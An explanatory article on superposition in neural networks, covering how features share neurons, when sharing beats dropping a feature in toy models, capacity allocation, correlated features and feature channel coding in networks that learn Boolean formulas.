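# Superposition and competition for neurons: why crowded neurons reject features during training

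## What does it mean for a network to hold more features than neurons?

In superposition, a neural network represents more features than it has neurons (or, more generally, dimensions). A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or computes, such as "this text is in French" or "these four variables are all true". When features outnumber neurons, some features must share neurons, and those that do interfere with one another. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside trained networks, study superposition because it would account for the many neurons that make no sense when examined one at a time. Superposition also implies that features compete for neurons, since a network with few neurons and many useful features cannot handle all of them equally well.

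### Neurons, training and features

A neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs x₁, x₂, … by a weight, adds the products together, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a non-linear function. In most of the small networks built to study superposition, that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

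output = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Suppose a neuron has weight 1 on each of four true-or-false inputs (1 for true, 0 for false) and a bias of −3. If all four inputs are true, the total is 4 − 3 = 1 and the neuron is active. If only three are true, the total is 0 and the neuron is inactive, so it computes "all four are true". The bias sets the threshold, and with a bias of −2 the neuron would also be active when any three of the four were true.

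Training sets the weights and biases, which start as small random numbers. A loss function L measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. Gradient descent finds the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves the weight a small step downhill, from w to w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is the step size. It repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody assigns features to neurons. Because the ReLU is flat below zero, the slope is zero for any example that gives a neuron a negative total, so that example doesn't change the neuron's incoming weights.

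The definition of a feature is less settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three. "Any function of the input" seems too broad to them, because it would make "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat" or "car". "Any property that humans understand" is too narrow, because a protein-folding network might learn some chemistry that nobody has named yet. They tentatively settle on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and concede that this definition is slightly circular. Small experiments mostly avoid the problem because the experimenter builds the features into the data.

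The outputs of a layer's m neurons, listed in order, form a vector in m-dimensional space. The usual assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature i has a direction vᵢ in that space and that the layer's activity is the sum

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …,

where fᵢ is the strength with which feature i is present. A feature with a neuron to itself has a direction like (0, 1, 0, 0). A feature spread over several neurons has a direction like (½, ½, −½, ½), which is a pattern over the neurons. The features themselves may be complicated functions of the input; only the step from features to activity has to be linear. There is a practical reason to expect such a format: neurons in the next layer take weighted sums, so they can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step. The assumption does not hold everywhere. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature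 Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, cite language models in which some quantities vary along curved surfaces and some concepts take up several dimensions.

### Where the hypothesis came from

A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. The word entered this literature with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study by OpenAI researchers of the image classifier InceptionV1. One neuron in that network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It does not seem to respond to anything cats and cars have in common, since the images that activate it most contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate items.

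Olah and colleagues' more telling example was a car detector. A neuron in the middle layers detects cars cleanly, by responding to windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. If cars and dogs were simply hard to separate, we would not expect the clean car neuron to exist. Olah and colleagues called this spreading superposition and conjectured that it frees neurons for other uses and does little harm as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. This is one circuit in one network, and they presented their wider claims about networks as deliberately speculative.

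Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trace the idea further back, to a proposal by Arora and colleagues that the vector for an ambiguous word is a superposition of the vectors for its senses. In 2022 they added a demonstration, training very small networks on artificial data. Because the features in such data are known beforehand, they could count how many each network kept.

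The superposition hypothesis rests on a fact of geometry and an assumption about data. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with m. The assumption is that features are sparse, meaning that any one input contains few of them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the intended regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features. When there are more features than neurons, the features can't each have their own neuron, so some neurons have to be polysemantic.

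### How features interfere

The inner product of two directions, written ⟨v₁, v₂⟩, is what one gets by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up. For directions of length 1 it equals the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they coincide, 0 at a right angle, −1 if they are opposite. The simplest way to read feature i from the layer's activity is to take the inner product of h with vᵢ. For directions of length 1 this gives

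⟨vᵢ, h⟩ = fᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ fⱼ, summed over every other feature j.

The term fᵢ is the signal and the rest is interference. Every other feature contributes its strength times its overlap with vᵢ. Feature j therefore doesn't interfere with feature i if their directions are at right angles or if feature j is absent from the input.

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show this, and Shi and colleagues use them as an example. Place three directions of length 1 in a plane at 120 degrees to one another:

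v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Each pair has an inner product of −½. Any three unit directions in a plane include at least one pair whose inner product is ½ or more in absolute value, so no arrangement has a smaller largest overlap. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the activity is h = (1, 0). Reading feature 2 then gives −½, although feature 2 is absent and the reading should be 0. If features can only be zero or positive, a reading of −½ must be an error, and applying a ReLU to the readings removes it. The table shows the same readout for other inputs.

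| Active features | Activity h | Readings of 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at strength 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2, both at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1 at strength 1, 2 at strength 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| all three at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, recovery is exact at any strength. When two are active, each weakens the other, and a feature less than half as strong as the other disappears from the readout. When all three are equally active, they cancel and produce the same result as an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

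This matters more when features often occur together. If the three features occur independently, each on 5% of inputs, two or more occur together on about 0.7% of inputs. That rises to 50% if each feature occurs on half of inputs.

The ReLU helps here only because every overlap is negative. If five directions are spaced evenly around the plane, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and have an inner product of 0.31, so the ReLU lets through a false reading of +0.31. A bias of −0.31 on the readout would remove this false reading but would also reduce a true reading of 1 to 0.69. Elhage and colleagues describe negative interference as free when a single feature is active, and a negative bias as a way of treating small positive interference as though it were negative.

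Under the definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues adopt, every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover each feature to within a stated tolerance. The second condition is needed because features can overlap without being recoverable. If you draw a thousand directions in a plane, nearly all of them will overlap, but no decoder can recover a thousand values from two numbers to any useful accuracy.

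### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is a hypothesis about why it occurs. People often treat the two as the same thing, but neurons can become polysemantic in at least three other ways.

Features can lie at right angles to one another without lining up with the neurons. For example, two features in a network with two neurons might have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their inner product is zero, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. In a less artificial case, a network can multiply two numbers x and y using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. A researcher who varies x and y separately will then find neurons that respond to both, even though the problem has only two dimensions. Chance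 can also produce neurons that respond to several features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with room for every feature, in which the random starting weights led several features towards the same neuron, and noise or a penalty favouring sparse activity then kept them there.

A network may also represent some features as something other than directions. For example, if low values of a neuron indicated one property and high values indicated another, the neuron would be polysemantic, but no inner product would describe how the two properties relate.

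A network might also have no features in the ordinary sense. If it had memorised a long list of unrelated items, it could give each one an arbitrary binary code. Any one neuron would then be active for about half the items, and those items would have nothing in common. Theorists have built networks that store data roughly this way, but they tend to need more precise weights than ordinary training is likely to produce.

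Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a large trained network comes from each source. Observations of polysemanticity also need careful interpretation. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the inputs that most activate a random direction show a coherent pattern about as often as those that most activate a real neuron. The evidence for superposition is strongest in small networks, where researchers know the features and can check their overlaps directly.

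### Sharing a dimension and sharing a neuron

In the three-feature example, the readout depended only on inner products, so rotating all three directions by the same angle changes every coordinate but no reading. Elhage and colleagues put this in matrix form. If the columns of W are the feature directions and O is any rotation, then (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW, so the rotated network behaves identically. Features in such a layer share dimensions, and the axes have no special status, so it is meaningless to ask which axis holds feature 1. Examples include word embeddings and the residual stream of a transformer, which is the running vector that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to.

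A ReLU on the layer itself makes the axes matter, because it acts on each coordinate separately. Applied to the three directions above, it leaves v₁ = (1, 0) unchanged, turns v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) into (0, 0.87), and turns v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87) into (0, 0), so feature 3 is lost. If the arrangement is first rotated by 180 degrees, feature 1 is lost instead. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for axes that matter in this way. When they trained small networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, features lined up with neurons, and some neurons served one feature while others served several. Their first task was only to reproduce the input, which didn't require that ReLU, and when it could, training raised the biases until the neurons behaved linearly. Neuron sharing is easier to study with tasks that need the non-linearity, such as computing logical conditions.

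Features on the same neuron not only overlap but also share one total, one bias and one ReLU. The earlier neuron that computes "all four are true" has weights of 1 on a group of four variables, A, and a bias of −3. If a second group of four variables, B, is added with the same weights and the bias is unchanged, the neuron outputs 1 when only the four variables in A are true and when only the four in B are true. It also outputs 1 when two variables in A and two in B are true, although neither group is all true. Changing the bias can't separate these cases because the total before the bias is 4 in each. Only other neurons, where A and B are grouped with different features, could distinguish them.

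Unequal weights create a different problem because the two conditions need different biases. If the weights on A grow to 2 while those on B stay at 1, condition A needs a bias of −6 to keep three true variables from activating the neuron, while condition B still needs −3. With a bias of −6, B can never activate the neuron on its own, but with −3, any two true variables of A activate it.

In a layer without a ReLU, two features at right angles need not interfere with each other. When features share a ReLU neuron, changing its bias moves the threshold for all of them. Gradient descent adjusts that bias by adding up the corrections from every example on which the neuron is active, whichever feature they concern, so the more features a neuron carries, the more of them influence its bias. Training has no step that ranks tasks and assigns neurons accordingly, although Olah and colleagues supposed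 that superposition conserves neurons for "more important tasks". This leaves open what determines which features get neurons when neurons are scarce.

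## When does sharing beat dropping a feature?

When two features share a dimension, the network makes errors when they interfere, but if it drops one of them, it makes an error whenever that feature appears. Whether sharing produces less error overall depends mostly on how often the features are active, and in a small enough network you can work this out with a few lines of algebra.

### The toy model

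The network that Elhage and colleagues trained has one job: squeeze a list of n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then restore the list. Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. It is simpler to work with p = 1 − S, the probability that a feature is active. The network computes

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

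Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. The same matrix W encodes and decodes, so each output is the inner-product readout of the previous section with a bias and a ReLU added:

x′ᵢ = ReLU(|Wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σ ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩xⱼ + bᵢ), summed over every other feature j.

Training minimises the average of

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts. In a real network some features matter more to the task than others, and the importance weights stand in for that.

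After training, a feature may be dropped, have its own dimension, or share dimensions with other features. If it is dropped, its column has shrunk to nearly zero, and the network can at best output the feature's average through the bias. If it has its own dimension, its column has length close to 1 and is at right angles to all the others. If it shares, its column overlaps with others.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two dimensions on five features of unequal importance. By changing only the sparsity, they could make features get their own dimension, share dimensions, or be dropped. When features were always active, the two most important took a dimension each and the network dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, the four most important formed two antipodal pairs, with the directions in each pair pointing exactly opposite ways, and the network still dropped the fifth. At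 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon. In a larger network, with 20 features and five dimensions, sharing began among the less important features and reached the most important ones only as sparsity rose further. A version without the ReLU kept the five most important features at every sparsity level.

### Two features and one dimension

Let two equally important features compete for a single dimension, so that W is just a pair of numbers.

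To drop the second feature, set W = (1, 0). The first feature then comes through intact and the second output is a constant. The best constant is the feature's mean, and the expected squared error is its variance. The feature is active with probability p, and a value spread evenly over [0, 1] has mean 1/2 and mean square 1/3, so the feature has mean p/2 and mean square p/3. The cost of dropping it is

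p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

The two features share the hidden value h = x₁ − x₂ when W = (1, −1) and the bias is zero. The outputs are then ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If at most one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, the larger value is reduced by the smaller and the smaller comes out as zero, so both errors equal the smaller value. For example, 0.9 and 0.4 come out as 0.5 and 0, an error of 0.4 on each.

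The chance that the smaller of two such values exceeds t is (1 − t)², so its density is 2(1 − t) and its mean square is

∫₀¹ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 2/3 − 2/4 = 1/6.

There are two errors of this size, and they occur with probability p². Sharing therefore costs p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3, and it wins when

p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, that is, when 7p/12 < 1/3, or p < 4/7 ≈ 0.57.

| p | Cost of dropping one | Cost of sharing |
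|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.213 |

At p = 0.01, sharing produces about a hundredth of the error that dropping does. The exact threshold matters less because it depends on these particular weights and this distribution. When both features are active, both outputs are too low, so a small positive bias would reduce the error and make sharing better than dropping over a slightly wider range.

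Shi and colleagues work the same example with features that are either 0 or 1, which moves the threshold further. Sharing then gives a loss of 2p², since two active features cancel completely. Dropping a feature and outputting 0 gives a loss of p, so the threshold is 1/2. If the network instead outputs the dropped feature's mean, the loss from dropping is p(1 − p) and the threshold falls to 1/3.

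### Simultaneous and alternating interference

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of individual neurons in language models, separates two kinds of interference that the calculation above treats together. Interference is simultaneous when both features are active, and alternating when only one is active and the network must avoid reporting the other. For independent features, simultaneous interference can arise on a fraction p² of inputs and alternating interference on 2p(1 − p), which is close to 2p when p is small. At p = 0.1, these fractions are 1% and 18%.

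Without the ReLU, alternating interference, the more frequent problem, adds more to the loss. The first output is then x₁ − x₂, which is wrong by x₂ whether or not feature 1 is active, and the total loss is 2p/3. At p = 0.1 the loss is 0.067, of which 0.060 comes from alternating interference. This is more than twice the loss from dropping a feature, so sharing in this way would be pointless.

With the ReLU, alternating interference adds no loss here, so all of the p²/3 comes from simultaneous interference. A better decoder could not remove this loss, because h = 0.5 can result from feature values of 0.5 and 0 or of 0.9 and 0.4. Representing the second feature removes about p/3 of loss and adds about p²/3, so the rarer the features, the larger the reduction is relative to the added loss.

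This depends on the overlap being negative. When some overlaps are positive, as in the pentagon, the loss from tolerating or suppressing false readings grows in proportion to p. Alternating interference adds little loss only to the extent that the decoder can filter it out.

### The phase diagram

Unequal importance changes the comparison. Suppose errors on the first feature count 1 and errors on the second count I, with I no greater than 1. Dropping the second feature costs I(p/3 − p²/4). Sharing costs (1 + I)p²/6, because the two errors are equal in size but carry different weights. Sharing wins when

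p < 4I/(2 + 5I).

For I = 1 this gives 4/7 again. For I = 0.1 the threshold drops to 0.16, because half of the interference falls on a feature that counts ten times as much. If I is above 1, the first feature is the one at risk of being dropped, and 1/I replaces I in the formula.

Elhage and colleagues studied the same question by training networks. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the probability that a feature is active from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. In one region of the resulting phase diagram, the network ignores the second feature. In another, it gives that feature the dimension and ignores the first. Where features are sparse and similar in importance, it stores both as an antipodal pair.

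They also calculated the loss of the three weight settings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) directly, and the boundaries fell in similar places. The boundaries are sharp because the loss curves of two settings cross there, so the best weights jump from one setting to the other. In the equal-importance case, they jump from (1, −1) to (1, 0) as p rises past 4/7, and the slope of the lowest achievable loss against p drops from 0.38 to 0.05.

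Several outside researchers reproduced these results before publication, and one of them, Tom McGrath of DeepMind, found a region missing from the map. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, he solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases. When both features are important and often active, both weights can settle near 0.71. Each output is then the average of the two features, and McGrath called the features "confused". The algebra above gives averaging a loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as dropping a feature when a bias can supply the mean. Without a bias, dropping a feature gives a loss of p/3, so averaging is better. McGrath also found that the best weights sometimes shift smoothly, which explains a blurred patch in the diagram where the three regions meet.

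Shi and colleagues caution that none of these diagrams proves the winning arrangement is the best possible one. The empirical maps show where training ended up, and the calculated ones compare only a few candidate settings.

### Dividing up capacity

With many features, "dropped", "shared" and "own dimension" become points on a scale. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

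Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has capacity 1, and a dropped feature has capacity 0. In an antipodal pair each feature has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. For three directions at 120 degrees the figure is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The capacities can never add up to more than the number of dimensions, so they behave like a budget.

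Elhage and colleagues had already defined the same quantity, which they called "dimensionality", and Shi and colleagues confirm the match by rearranging the two formulas. In a network with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions, the features' dimensionalities clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8. Each value corresponds to a regular shape, such as a tetrahedron for 3/4 or a pentagon for 2/5. Antipodal pairs, in which two features point in opposite directions, were the best arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this regular geometry was partly a quirk of their model.

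When a network divides a fixed capacity budget optimally among features, moving capacity from one feature to another can't lower the loss. Suppose features A and B are both partly represented, and extra capacity would lower the loss at a rate of 5 if it went to A and 3 if it went to B. Moving a little capacity from B to A would then lower the loss, so the allocation isn't optimal. At the optimum, the marginal benefit −∂L/∂Cᵢ must therefore equal the same value λ for every partly represented feature. A feature with a full dimension may have a marginal benefit above λ, because it can't take any more capacity, and a dropped feature may have one below λ, because it has no capacity to remove.

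Scherlis and colleagues derive this rule from two assumptions: extra capacity never raises the loss, and every allocation within the budget is achievable with some matrix W. Partial capacity also requires diminishing returns. If each increase in capacity made the next more valuable, it would be best to give one feature full capacity before giving any to another, and nothing would be shared.

To get actual numbers, they studied a network that must compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², using fewer squaring neurons than there are features. Here vᵢ plays the part of importance, and the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is

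(k − 1) Σ (|Wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

with the second sum over all pairs of different features. The first term penalises getting a feature's own contribution wrong. The second penalises correlations between features that the network produces and the data lack, which is interference. The number k is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴, and it is large when a feature is usually zero and occasionally far from zero. A bell curve has k = 3. A feature that is active with probability p, and then spread evenly over a range centred on zero, has k = 9/(5p).

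Sparsity therefore raises k, which makes interference matter less relative to the first term. If k is 3 or less, every feature gets either a full dimension or none. If k is above 3, the network drops features with vᵢ below 2λ/(k − 1), gives a full dimension to those with vᵢ above λ, and gives those in between a fraction of a dimension that rises linearly with importance.

In an example with six features and three neurons, five features have importance 1 and the sixth has importance V. If each feature is active 10% of the time, k is 18. According to the formulas, the model then drops the sixth feature when V is below 0.18, gives it a whole dimension when V is above 2.1, and has it share in between. At V = 1, all six features have capacity 1/2. If each feature is active half the time, k is 3.6 and the sixth feature shares only when V is between 0.85 and 1.16.

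The allocation rule is more general than these thresholds. Scherlis and colleagues compared their sum-of-squares network with the reconstruction network of Elhage and colleagues. Both went from all-or-nothing allocation to sharing as sparsity increased, but their diagrams differed. In the reconstruction network, a large region of the diagram sat near a capacity of exactly 1/2, and with six features in three dimensions, a feature could share even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest. The sum-of-squares network showed neither pattern. Its shared features also formed one large group in which each neuron represented many features, while the reconstruction network tended to split into small separate groups. So the task and the activation function affect how polysemantic the neurons become, even when the features are equally sparse.

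### Features that occur together

Everything so far assumes independent features. In real data, wheels and windscreens turn up together, and a text in French is rarely also a text in Japanese. The two-feature calculation shows how much this matters. Keep each feature active with probability p, but vary how often the two coincide, and add the averaged setting, where both weights are 0.71:

| The two features are active together | Drop one, output its mean | Store as +1 and −1 | Store their average |
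|---|---|---|---|
| never | p/3 − p²/4 | 0 | p/3 |
| by chance | p/3 − p²/4 | p²/3 | p/3 − p²/4 |
| always, with independent values | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 | p/12 |

Features that never occur together can share a dimension without adding error, however common they are. When two features always occur together, storing them in opposite directions is worse than dropping one, because they interfere every time they appear. The best use of a single dimension in that case is to store their average and discard their difference.

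In the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, anticorrelated features tended to take opposite directions. Correlated features lay at right angles if there was room, so they didn't interfere. With less room they lay side by side, and with still less the network stored only their average, as principal component analysis, the standard method for compressing correlated data, would.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that this account still treats interference too much as noise. If "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, then a small rise in the "Christmas" reading when "December" is present is partly correct. They call such interference constructive. They trained the same kind of network to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words occurred in passages from Wikipedia. The twelve months formed a circle, with seasonal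 words near the months they accompany. Under strong compression, to 200 dimensions, words also clustered by meaning.

In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues found that the network's strategy depended on the number of dimensions. They generated 12 features whose correlations follow a cycle, like those between the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle and used their correlations. With six to ten, it placed them in antipodal pairs and used the ReLU to filter the interference. With 12, it gave each feature its own dimension.

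Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favours projecting correlated features onto shared dimensions over filtering. Filtering requires a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. Projecting the features onto m shared dimensions needs a total of only m. In the Wikipedia experiment, the clusters faded when the network had 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay. Language models usually train with weight decay on highly correlated data, so the tidy polytopes reported in 2022 are probably a poor guide to their geometry. There is still a trade-off between a feature's value and the interference it causes, but that interference can be beneficial.

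### What the optimum leaves open

Suppose a network with 30 dimensions stores 60 equally important, independent features as antipodal pairs. There are about 3 × 10⁴⁰ ways to pair them up, and all have the same expected loss. The theory of capacity assigns each feature a capacity of 1/2 but doesn't determine which features are paired together.

Networks trained in the same setting can arrange the same features differently. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares ten networks per setting, measuring how closely the angles between particular features agree across networks. With six uncorrelated features in two dimensions, the average agreement was 0.18, on a scale where 1 means identical. When correlations ran across all the features, it rose to 0.92. Correlations in the data can therefore determine which features end up close together, but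 without them the outcome depends on the random starting weights and the course of training.

That path towards the best arrangement includes sudden jumps. Elhage and colleagues tracked the capacities of individual features in a network that ended with only antipodal pairs. Little changed for long stretches, and then some features jumped to a different capacity or swapped places with others, while the loss dropped abruptly. They suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many such small jumps. In another experiment, with two sets of three correlated features in three dimensions, training passed through several distinct arrangements, and different runs took different routes.

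Training can also stop short of the optimum. In McGrath's exact solution, the loss sometimes has two separate minima, and close to a boundary of the phase diagram, far fewer starting points may lead to the better one than to the worse one. This is probably one reason the clearest pictures in this literature come from selected runs. Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for each diagram of a version with ten features and five hidden ReLU neurons, and displayed the network with the lowest loss.

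In the main toy model, features can't compete for a particular neuron, because the hidden layer has no ReLU to make its axes different from any other direction. Such competition requires a network that computes something with its neurons. In that kind of network, a feature's chance of getting a particular neuron may depend on the initial weights.

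## How do features compute through shared neurons, and how many fit?

When two groups of variables share a neuron, the network needs other neurons to distinguish "all of group A" from "half of A and half of B". In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) describe an arrangement that makes this possible, called feature channel coding, in which each feature uses several neurons and any two features share only some of them. They found that gradient descent produces this arrangement in small networks that learn Boolean formulas, and measured how many features such a network can hold before making errors.

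### Building a channel by hand

The scheme began as a construction on paper. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, set the weights of a network directly so that it would compute many ANDs at once. In a simplified version, the feature "x₃ AND x₆" runs through neurons 4 and 10. Both inputs have weight 1 on those two neurons and weight 0 everywhere else. With a bias of −1, each of the two neurons outputs

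ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1),

which is 1 if both inputs are true and 0 otherwise. The set {4, 10} is the feature's code. Its only job is to bring the right inputs together on the same neurons, where the bias and the ReLU do the logic. An input that belongs to several features gets weights on all of their codes.

The next layer reads a feature by averaging over the neurons in its code, which allows codes to overlap. Suppose "x₂ AND x₄" has the code {1, 2, 5} and "x₇ AND x₉" has the code {2, 8, 11}. If only x₂ and x₇ are true, neither feature is present, but neuron 2 receives both inputs and outputs 1. The other four neurons receive one input each and output 0. Each feature's average is therefore 1/3, and a threshold at 1/2 removes the error. If each code contained only neuron 2, both averages would be 1.

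Adler and Shavit pick the codes at random, which keeps most overlaps small, and apply a threshold after each stage. The threshold restores exact zeros and ones, so errors don't build up from layer to layer.

### What gradient descent found

To test whether training would produce anything similar, Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. They split the 16 input variables into eight pairs and trained the network to detect whether both variables were true in at least one pair: (x₃ AND x₁₁) OR (x₉ AND x₁₃) OR (x₀ AND x₄), and so on. The training data were 30,000 random inputs, each with two to six true variables.

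The trained weights looked patternless at first. Adler and colleagues then put the columns of paired variables side by side and kept only the neurons with positive output weights, which count as evidence for "true". On those neurons, the two columns of each pair were almost identical. The positive weights gave these codes, among others:

| Feature | Code |
|---|---|
| x₃ AND x₁₁ | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
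| x₉ AND x₁₃ | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| x₅ AND x₁₂ | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

All three features use neuron 6. Neuron 4 serves four features, so its activity alone doesn't reveal which pair is complete.

Each neuron in a code computes a soft AND, ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − b), where b is learned and need not be 1. Across ten networks trained on formulas of this kind, the neurons with positive output weights had an average bias of −0.61, compared with close to zero in networks trained on a plain OR. If the weights are 1 and b is 0.61, the neuron outputs 1.39 when both inputs are true and still outputs 0.39 when only one is.

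These leaks add up to false signals. When x₃ and x₄ are true and every other input is false, no pair is complete, but the codes for (x₃, x₁₁) and (x₀, x₄) share neurons 0 and 4. x₃ and x₄ both reach those two neurons and produce some evidence for "true". The evidence is weaker than for a complete pair such as (x₃, x₁₁), whose inputs share six neurons.

Neuron 3 offsets what is left. Its output weight is negative, so its activity counts as evidence for "false". Its positive weights on x₃ and x₄ make it activate strongly when both are true. Its weights on x₃ and x₁₁ have opposite signs, so they largely cancel when both are true, and the neuron contributes little. The other neurons with negative output weights also have opposite signs on the two members of a pair, so each detects when one member is true without the other. A neuron with weights of +1 on x₃ and −1 on x₁₁ misses the case where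 only x₁₁ is true, so the network needs other neurons with the signs reversed.

The codes are clear enough to reveal the formula without running the network. Adler and colleagues took the absolute values of the first-layer weights and matched each column with the one it correlated with most. When the network had seen enough data to learn its task, this procedure recovered nearly all the pairs.

Sixteen neurons were enough to give each of the eight features its own neuron, with no interference, but training produced overlapping codes. Adler and colleagues conjecture that this happens because there are far more ways to assign overlapping codes than separate ones. There are at most 9¹⁶, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, ways to give each neuron to one feature or to none. If features can share neurons, there are about 2¹²⁸, or 3 × 10³⁸, ways to choose the eight codes. This remains a guess, because many of those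 choices would not work and counting codes is not the same as counting the points where gradient descent settles.

### Clauses of four variables

The larger experiments again use clauses joined by OR. Each clause consists of four variables joined by AND and is one feature. Each neuron has four weights for a clause, one per variable, and Adler and colleagues classify each set of four by its signs alone. Two sign patterns account for most of the computation.

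On neurons with positive output weights (positive neurons), the useful pattern is 4P, four positive weights. The neuron then computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − b). With weights of 1, an exact AND needs b = 3. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026), a later study of the same kind of network, gives b = 1, which is correct only for two variables. With four variables and b = 1, any two true variables activate the neuron.

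On neurons with negative output weights (negative neurons), the typical pattern is 3N1P, with three negative weights and one positive. Adler and colleagues illustrate it with weights of +2, −1, −1 and −1 and a bias of +1:

| True variables in the clause | Total | Evidence for "false" |
|---|---|---|
| all four | 0 | none |
| the one with positive weight and two others | 1 | 1 |
| the one with positive weight and one other | 2 | 2 |
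| the three with negative weights | −2 | none |

The neuron is inactive when all four variables in the clause are true and active when one of the negatively weighted variables is false. It stays inactive when only the positively weighted variable is false. If two 3N1P neurons have their positive weights on different variables, at least one of them is active whenever exactly three of the four variables are true.

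A clause's full code is spread over many neurons. Its local code is the part at a single neuron, such as 4P or 3N1P. Bebchuk and Shavit consider these two patterns the standard local codes for the task, but not the only ones, since trained networks also contain other sign patterns.

### When errors begin

Adler and colleagues trained networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons on formulas of 2 to 64 clauses, and averaged the results over ten random formulas at each setting. Half of the 20,000 training examples made some clause true. In the other half, three of a clause's four variables were true. Both kinds of example had four to six true variables in total, so the number of true variables did not distinguish them.

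In most of these networks, a fixed matrix scrambled the inputs before they reached the hidden layer. Adler and colleagues undid the scrambling before reading the signs, and a check without scrambling gave similar results.

A network with 64 neurons and four clauses had about 14 local 4P codes per clause. As the number of clauses rose, codes per clause fell, and training error appeared when there were about as many clauses as neurons. At all three network sizes, the average had just dropped to between 1.5 and 2 codes per clause when this happened. The number of clauses with no 4P code rose in step with the error, although the networks tolerated a few such clauses.

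Networks with several outputs behaved in much the same way. An answer counted as correct only if every output was right. With 32 hidden neurons and eight clauses per output, accuracy was 97% for two outputs and 95% for three. With four outputs, there were as many clauses as neurons, and about a third of the answers were wrong.

Adler and colleagues conclude that the networks fail because they run out of room for codes and have no other method to use. The evidence fits but is only correlational. Adding clauses makes the task harder in several ways at once, and nobody removed codes from a working network to see whether the same errors appeared. Overlap between codes might also cause the failures. Adler and colleagues measured the average overlap between pairs of clauses and saw no sign that it did, though an average could hide a few pairs that overlap badly.

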